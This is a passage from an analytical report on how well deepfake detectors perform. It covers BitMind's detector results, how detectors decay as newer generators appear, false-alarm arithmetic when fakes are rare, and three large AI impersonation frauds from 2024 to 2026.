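Besides the AUROC, Miyachi and Uys report recall, the share of fakes caught, at a threshold that flags 1% of genuine media. All the results below are for the April version. The first two rows use Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of media that circulated on social media in 2024. The last four rows use images that other researchers had altered to fool a group of seven detectors that did not include BitMind's.

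| Test | AUROC | Fakes caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Social media images from 2024 | 0.915 | 58% |
| Social media videos from 2024 | 0.822 | 24% |
| Images from the evasion test, unaltered | 0.969 | 71% |
| Changed by up to 8 of 255 levels | 0.894 | 44% |
| Changed by up to 16 levels | 0.821 | 26% |
| Changed by up to 32 levels | 0.695 | 11% |

About three in four of the fake videos from 2024 would get past a detector set this strictly. At BitMind's default threshold of 0.5, the detector caught 58% of them but also flagged 14% of the genuine videos. BitMind's AUROC is strong, matching or slightly exceeding that of the best commercial detector the collection's creators had tested. But at the default threshold, a site that receives a million genuine videos a day would get 140,000 false alarms, too many to review.

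The altered images are a fairly easy test of how well BitMind's detector withstands attackers who adapt, because these attackers had practised only on other detectors. Even so, the smallest alterations in the table reduced the share of fakes caught from 71% to 44%. An attacker who queried the detector while designing the alterations would probably evade it more often, and the public can query it through BitMind's service.

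The detector also had a weakness that an attacker could exploit by choosing the Hourglass generator. In a test with images from 21 generators, the AUROC was at least 0.999 for 18 of them but only 0.856 for Hourglass. Most current image generators create a compressed representation and then decode it into pixels, whereas Hourglass works directly on pixels. Miyachi and Uys suspect that their detector relies partly on traces from the decoding step, though it reliably detected images from some other generators that lack this step.

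In a separate test, the generator entrants had a chance to respond to the detector. Miyachi and Uys ran the detector's 15 April version on 16,068 images and 17,039 videos that the competition's generator entrants produced in late June and early July. It flagged 92% of the images and 80% of the videos, and these rates hardly changed over three weeks.

This is the most direct evidence from the three competitions of how a finished detector performs on later fakes, but it has two important gaps. The later material contained no genuine images or videos, so the test could not measure a false-alarm rate. The 80% was measured at a threshold that flagged 14% of genuine videos in the social media collection, and a stricter threshold would catch fewer fakes.

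The generator entrants also had little reason to target the April version. Their bonus depended on fooling the detectors competing at the time, which had probably changed since April. An entrant could also earn the bonus by switching to the newest generator, without studying any detector. Attackers could in principle respond to BitMind's detectors, but this test doesn't show how well the April version would withstand someone trying to defeat it. The three versions were compared on a fixed test set, so generators couldn't respond to the newest detector, as in the other competitions.

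### Giving the attackers the last move

Organisers could change the order without redesigning the competition. After the detector deadline, they could freeze the best detectors and give the generator teams a few weeks and a limited number of queries to produce new fakes. They would score the frozen detectors on those fakes and on fresh genuine samples, at the thresholds set before the deadline. Tian and Rizoiu did something similar in simulation. The technical obstacles are small, since NIST already plans to have generator teams hand over working models, and detector teams could do the same.

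Companies might be reluctant to let generator teams query their detectors, because the answers can help an attacker train a surrogate model and a successful entry would be a working attack on a product that customers already use. Organisers could limit the risk by keeping the new fakes private until the detector teams had retrained their detectors, but they would still have to trust the generator teams.

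They would also need generator teams that keep trying. Half of the generator teams in NIST's pilot left after one round, and ASVspoof offered its contributors no prize. BitMind's payments encourage attackers to stay. A bonus for fooling one named, frozen detector would also give them a reason to study that detector.

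## What is seen outside the laboratory

Competition organisers know which items are fake because they commissioned the fakes. Nobody has a complete list of the deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, video and audio of people) that circulate on social media or turn up in fraud, so researchers have to find them and work out which items are genuine.

### Deepfakes that circulated in 2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced the collection on which BitMind later tested its detector. The media came from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit website where journalists, and later anyone, could submit suspicious media, and from posts that X users had flagged as possibly manipulated. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

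Seven people labelled the items. They traced each one to its original source where they could, consulted professional fact-checkers, and looked for signs such as lips that don't match the words. They left out anything they couldn't settle. When the team's leader rechecked a tenth of the collection, the new labels differed from the original ones for 7% to 9% of items, mostly over whether the evidence was clear enough. At most 2.1% were disputes between "real" and "fake".

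They then ran nine open-source detectors on the collection and compared their AUROCs with those on the data their developers had used. They also trained the detectors further on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest.

| Detector | Original test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT (video) | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN (video) | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
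| Styleflow (video) | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| AASIST (audio) | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 (audio) | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 (audio) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| UFD (images) | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE (images) | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| NPR (images) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Chandra and colleagues report that detectors' AUROC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The figures in the table match for audio and images, but show a fall of only about 41% for video. A detector that loses half of a nearly perfect AUROC performs at about the level of chance.

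Further training restored most of the audio detectors' lost performance, so their designs could evidently learn to recognise these fakes, but their earlier training data had included nothing similar. However, the training and test portions came from the same year and the same sources. The last column therefore shows the value of current data, but gives little evidence of how well the retrained detectors would perform on the next year's fakes.

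Commercial detectors did much better. Chandra and colleagues tested 22 models from seven companies, whose results they had to keep anonymous. The best had an AUROC of 0.79 for video, 0.93 for audio and 0.90 for images, but none reached 90% accuracy. The audio result is probably too favourable, because some labels depended on the kind of product being tested. When the labellers couldn't trace a recording, they called it fake only if it had audible signs of manipulation and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it.

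The way people submitted items also affects the scores. Users often turned to TrueMedia.org when they couldn't judge an item themselves, which makes the collection harder to classify than an average day's posts. But the collection also leaves out fakes that nobody suspected, which has the opposite effect on the scores.

### Face swaps and identity checks

A customer who opens a bank account online may have to photograph their face, and a fraudster can use face-swapping software to appear as someone else. Pirogov and Artemev designed a test for this situation in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025). Both worked for Sumsub, which sells identity verification and so benefits if free detectors look inadequate, but they published their code and images for others to check.

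Pirogov and Artemev made more than 500,000 fakes by swapping faces in three public photo collections with two ready-made programs, SimSwap and Inswapper. Despite their paper's title, the fakes are not fraud attempts that Sumsub received. Of the six open-source detectors tested, SBI did best, with an AUROC of 0.955 on SimSwap's fakes and 0.759 on Inswapper's. Three others scored between 0.51 and 0.57 on both.

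Pirogov and Artemev then altered the fakes in ways that need no knowledge of the detector. Shrinking the images to 128 pixels lowered SBI's AUROC to 0.386 for SimSwap and 0.335 for Inswapper. Another detector, MAT, improved from about 0.80 to 0.89 after JPEG compression. They appear to have altered only the fakes, which would explain the improvement, because a detector that scores compressed images as more likely to be fake does better when the genuine images are uncompressed. The text detector RADAR improved for the same reason when only machine-written text was reworded. Genuine customers also send small, compressed photographs, so neither SBI's fall nor MAT's rise would carry over directly to a real service.

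A newer detector, from BitMind, performs better on the same images. Miyachi and Uys report that it had an AUROC of 0.936 on the unaltered set and 0.799 on the shrunken one. Across all versions, it caught 53% of the fakes at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photographs.

### How quickly detectors go out of date

*Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector, trained at the Alan Turing Institute in London, that reached an AUROC above 0.998 on the fakes of its day. The share of fakes it caught fell by more than 30% on fakes made with techniques from six months later.

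*Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) sorted 67 image generators by release date. The best existing detector in the comparison had an average AUROC of 0.992 on generators from 2022 or earlier, but 0.788 on those from 2026. The paper's own method, SaySee, fell only from 0.993 to 0.924, although its developers used no generated images to build it. They took a large model trained on images and text, used written descriptions to find what it associates with "AI-generated", and set the threshold with real photographs. The method depends on the model having learned that concept in training. With CLIP, an older model, it did little better than chance.

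*AIGI-26* (2026) tested 15 published detectors on modern image generators, and most were right about half the time. Three missed at least 99.8% of the generated images. Retraining on current images helped, but the results were not always usable. CNND, an older design, caught 83.5% of the fakes in a different collection after retraining on the new images, but it also flagged 51% of the genuine images. For video, *DF26* (2026) reports that most detectors did well on an established collection but worse on the output of seven recent generators.

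These tests use fakes that researchers generated. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) instead uses images that people posted on X and others challenged in Community Notes, the platform's crowdsourced fact-checking system. Specialised detectors and general vision-language models both became worse over time at telling AI-generated images from authentic ones. The labels are imperfect, partly because note writers sometimes cite an AI assistant's opinion as evidence, but in a manual check 91% of the "AI-generated" labels for images were correct.

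The evidence for audio is more mixed. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) reports that a machine detector was 95.5% accurate in 2021 and 94.5% accurate in 2026. These figures cannot show whether a detector left unchanged since 2021 would have stayed as accurate. Accuracy also dropped to about 84% on two newer families of speech generator. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) says that nine of 11 downloadable detectors scored between 48% and 63% on current voice clones. The paper promotes a commercial detector, but Chandra and colleagues found much the same for recordings from 2024.

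*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) examined how reliable a detector's confidence scores were on 21 generators released between 2016 and 2024. The scores were less reliable for generators whose fakes the detector was worse at recognising. Once the analysis accounted for this, release date had no significant effect, though a sample of 21 generators could have missed a modest one. The result suggests that a detector's owner should test it on each important new generator rather than retrain it on a fixed schedule.

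### When fakes are rare

Test collections usually contain about as many fakes as genuine items, but ordinary traffic does not. Suppose a site receives 10,000 videos, 10 of them fake, and runs a detector that catches 24% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine videos, as BitMind's did on the 2024 social media videos. On average, the detector would catch 2.4 fakes and wrongly flag about 100 genuine videos, so about one in 43 flagged videos would be fake.

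In the next table, the detector stays the same and only the share of fakes changes. The last row uses the share from the test, which had 385 fake videos and 429 genuine ones.

| Fakes among 10,000 videos | Fakes caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 100 | 2% |
| 100 | 24 | 99 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 240 | 90 | 73% |
| 4,730 | 1,135 | 53 | 96% |

Someone who saw only the test results would expect nearly every alarm to be right. But if 10 of 10,000 videos were fake, even a detector that caught all 10 would be wrong in about ten of every eleven alarms at the same false-alarm rate of about 1%. If it caught only 24% of fakes, as the original did, it could flag only about one genuine video in 4,200 for half of its alarms to be right.

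The harm done by a hundred false alarms depends on the response to them. A bank could telephone a hundred customers before releasing their payments. A platform that automatically deleted a hundred genuine videos to remove two fakes would do more harm than good. Running the detector only where fakes are common, such as on posts that several users have already reported, helps because a larger share of the alarms will be correct, as in the lower rows of the table.

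### Three impersonation cases

In the best-known cases of AI impersonation, the fake had to convince an employee rather than a classifier. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) describes the theft of $25 million from the engineering company Arup in 2024. A finance employee authorised the transfer after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic. The employee's recognition of the people on the screen was the check that failed, and there is no indication that the fraudsters had to get past an automated detector.

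A second case is still before the courts. In November 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), in *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*, announced an indictment over an alleged $129 million fraud. The department uses "super intelligence" here to mean AI. Police had arrested the three defendants, who are presumed innocent, in Spain and the United Kingdom, and the United States was seeking their extradition. According to Edelson (2026), in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*, prosecutors accuse the group of using AI-generated voices and faces to pose as executives and lawyers.

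Brinsa (2026), in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, quotes from the indictment an email that an employee at a large New York investment bank received in October 2024. The email seemed to come from the chief executive, arrived through an electronic-signature service with a non-disclosure agreement attached, and named an outside lawyer to call. According to a handwritten script, if an employee asked whether anyone else had signed, the fake lawyer was to reply that the boss had expected the question and that nobody had signed yet.

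Prosecutors say the group tried to get about $2.85 million from this bank. According to Brinsa, the employee authorised a wire, but back-office staff made a second check and stopped it. It is unclear whether any of the targeted companies used a detector on the calls.

The third case came to light in September 2026. Fideuram, a private bank owned by Intesa Sanpaolo, lost nearly €100 million. *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the bank's chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer. *Deepfake Attack* (CaraComp, 2026), published by a company that sells face-recognition software, puts the loss at €95 million and says that the fraudsters used a cloned voice on a call. The role of the synthetic voice is less certain than the loss, since the first account describes a messaging scam. Here too, a person misjudged who they were talking to, and there is no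 clear evidence that a detector was involved.

People do not reliably recognise synthetic speech. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, 1,768 participants recognised 71% of synthetic recordings in 2026, almost the same as in a smaller study in 2021. Over the same period, the share of genuine recordings they accepted as real fell from 73% to 64%. Listeners had become more suspicious of all recordings without getting better at telling them apart. An employee who is told to listen more carefully might therefore reject more real executives and still believe the fake ones. Calling back on a known number or requiring a second person's approval doesn't depend on how convincing the voice is.

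Few detectors are designed for live calls. Raza classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025. Of the 389 that addressed a particular threat, 71% dealt with manipulated video of public figures, and none was mainly about detecting a scam during a live call. The count relied on keywords and covered security conferences thinly, so it may have missed some papers. Raza also notes that during the 2024 elections, journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users, rather than detectors, exposed most of the political fakes.

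### What the fraud figures cover

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center publishes annual figures from victims' reports, the closest thing the United States has to an official count. According to Raza, complaints flagged as involving synthetic media have grown more than tenfold over the years with figures. Some of the growth could come from victims who have learned to suspect AI.

Losses are harder to establish. Raza writes that reported losses from such fraud run into billions of dollars, but charts complaints instead, because the FBI counts many voice-clone frauds as business email compromise. In this broad category, criminals pose as executives or suppliers to obtain payments. Much of that fraud needs no AI, so the category's total would overstate the losses from synthetic voices. Counting only the complaints flagged as synthetic media would understate them, because some victims never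 learn that the voice was fake and some companies never report the theft.

Surveys give larger numbers but weaker evidence. *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) describes a survey in which three quarters of cybersecurity leaders said their organisation had faced a suspected deepfake incident in the past year. A quarter of the victims had lost more than $1 million. "Suspected" could cover anything from a confirmed voice clone to a poor phone connection, and organisations that have had such an incident may be more willing to respond.

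None of these figures measures how often fakes got past automated detectors. Companies have little reason to report the fakes they block and may not know about the ones they miss.

### No documented case of a generator trained against its victim's detector

None of these incidents or collections includes an attack in which someone trained a generator against the victim's own detector. Such attacks work in the laboratory, but this evidence does not show that anyone has used one in a real fraud.

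Three cases are also far too few to establish the opposite. If a third of all large impersonation frauds involved such a generator, three cases chosen at random would still include none about 30% of the time. These three were not chosen at random, because they are all frauds that somebody discovered and reported. When a spoof passes an automated identity check, the record shows a verified customer, so the fraud may go unnoticed.

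Even after discovering a fake, investigators can rarely tell how its maker trained the generator. The fake may have passed a detector because the attacker tuned it against that detector, or because the detector was out of date. Investigators would need the attacker's code or a record of the attacker's practice runs to know which. Bot Mutiny's *AI CEO Impersonation Fraud* (2026) points out that the Department of Justice did not name the tools used in the $129 million case.

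The cases show that criminals can steal very large sums without attacking a detector. A fraudster who can persuade an employee over the telephone has little reason to spend weeks training a model. The cases are therefore not a test of whether a detector trained against a generator would withstand an attack.

Easier methods may be enough to get past a detector. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) points out that someone who wants to pass off a generated image can switch to a newer public generator. Pirogov and Artemev write that fraudsters favour face-swapping programs that need no training for each new face. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, background music lowered the accuracy of the retrained audio detectors by about 18%, and people who make deepfakes commonly add music anyway.

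Many deceivers don't need a generator. Chrysidis and colleagues classified about 66,000 posts with images and 86,000 with videos that Community Notes contributors had called misleading. About 60% of the images and 76% of the videos were genuine but falsely described. AI had generated 16% of the images and 13% of the videos. Even a perfect detector of synthetic media would pass the genuine images and videos.

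Attackers would gain most from training against a detector where an automated check is the only one and they can try again after a failure, as with some online account openings. If more companies used detectors to screen callers before they reached staff, attackers would have more reason to train against those too. A company could look for such attacks in its records, where an attacker learning from the detector's results would probably leave a long series of slightly different fakes. An attacker who had practised on a surrogate detector might need only one attempt and so leave no such series.
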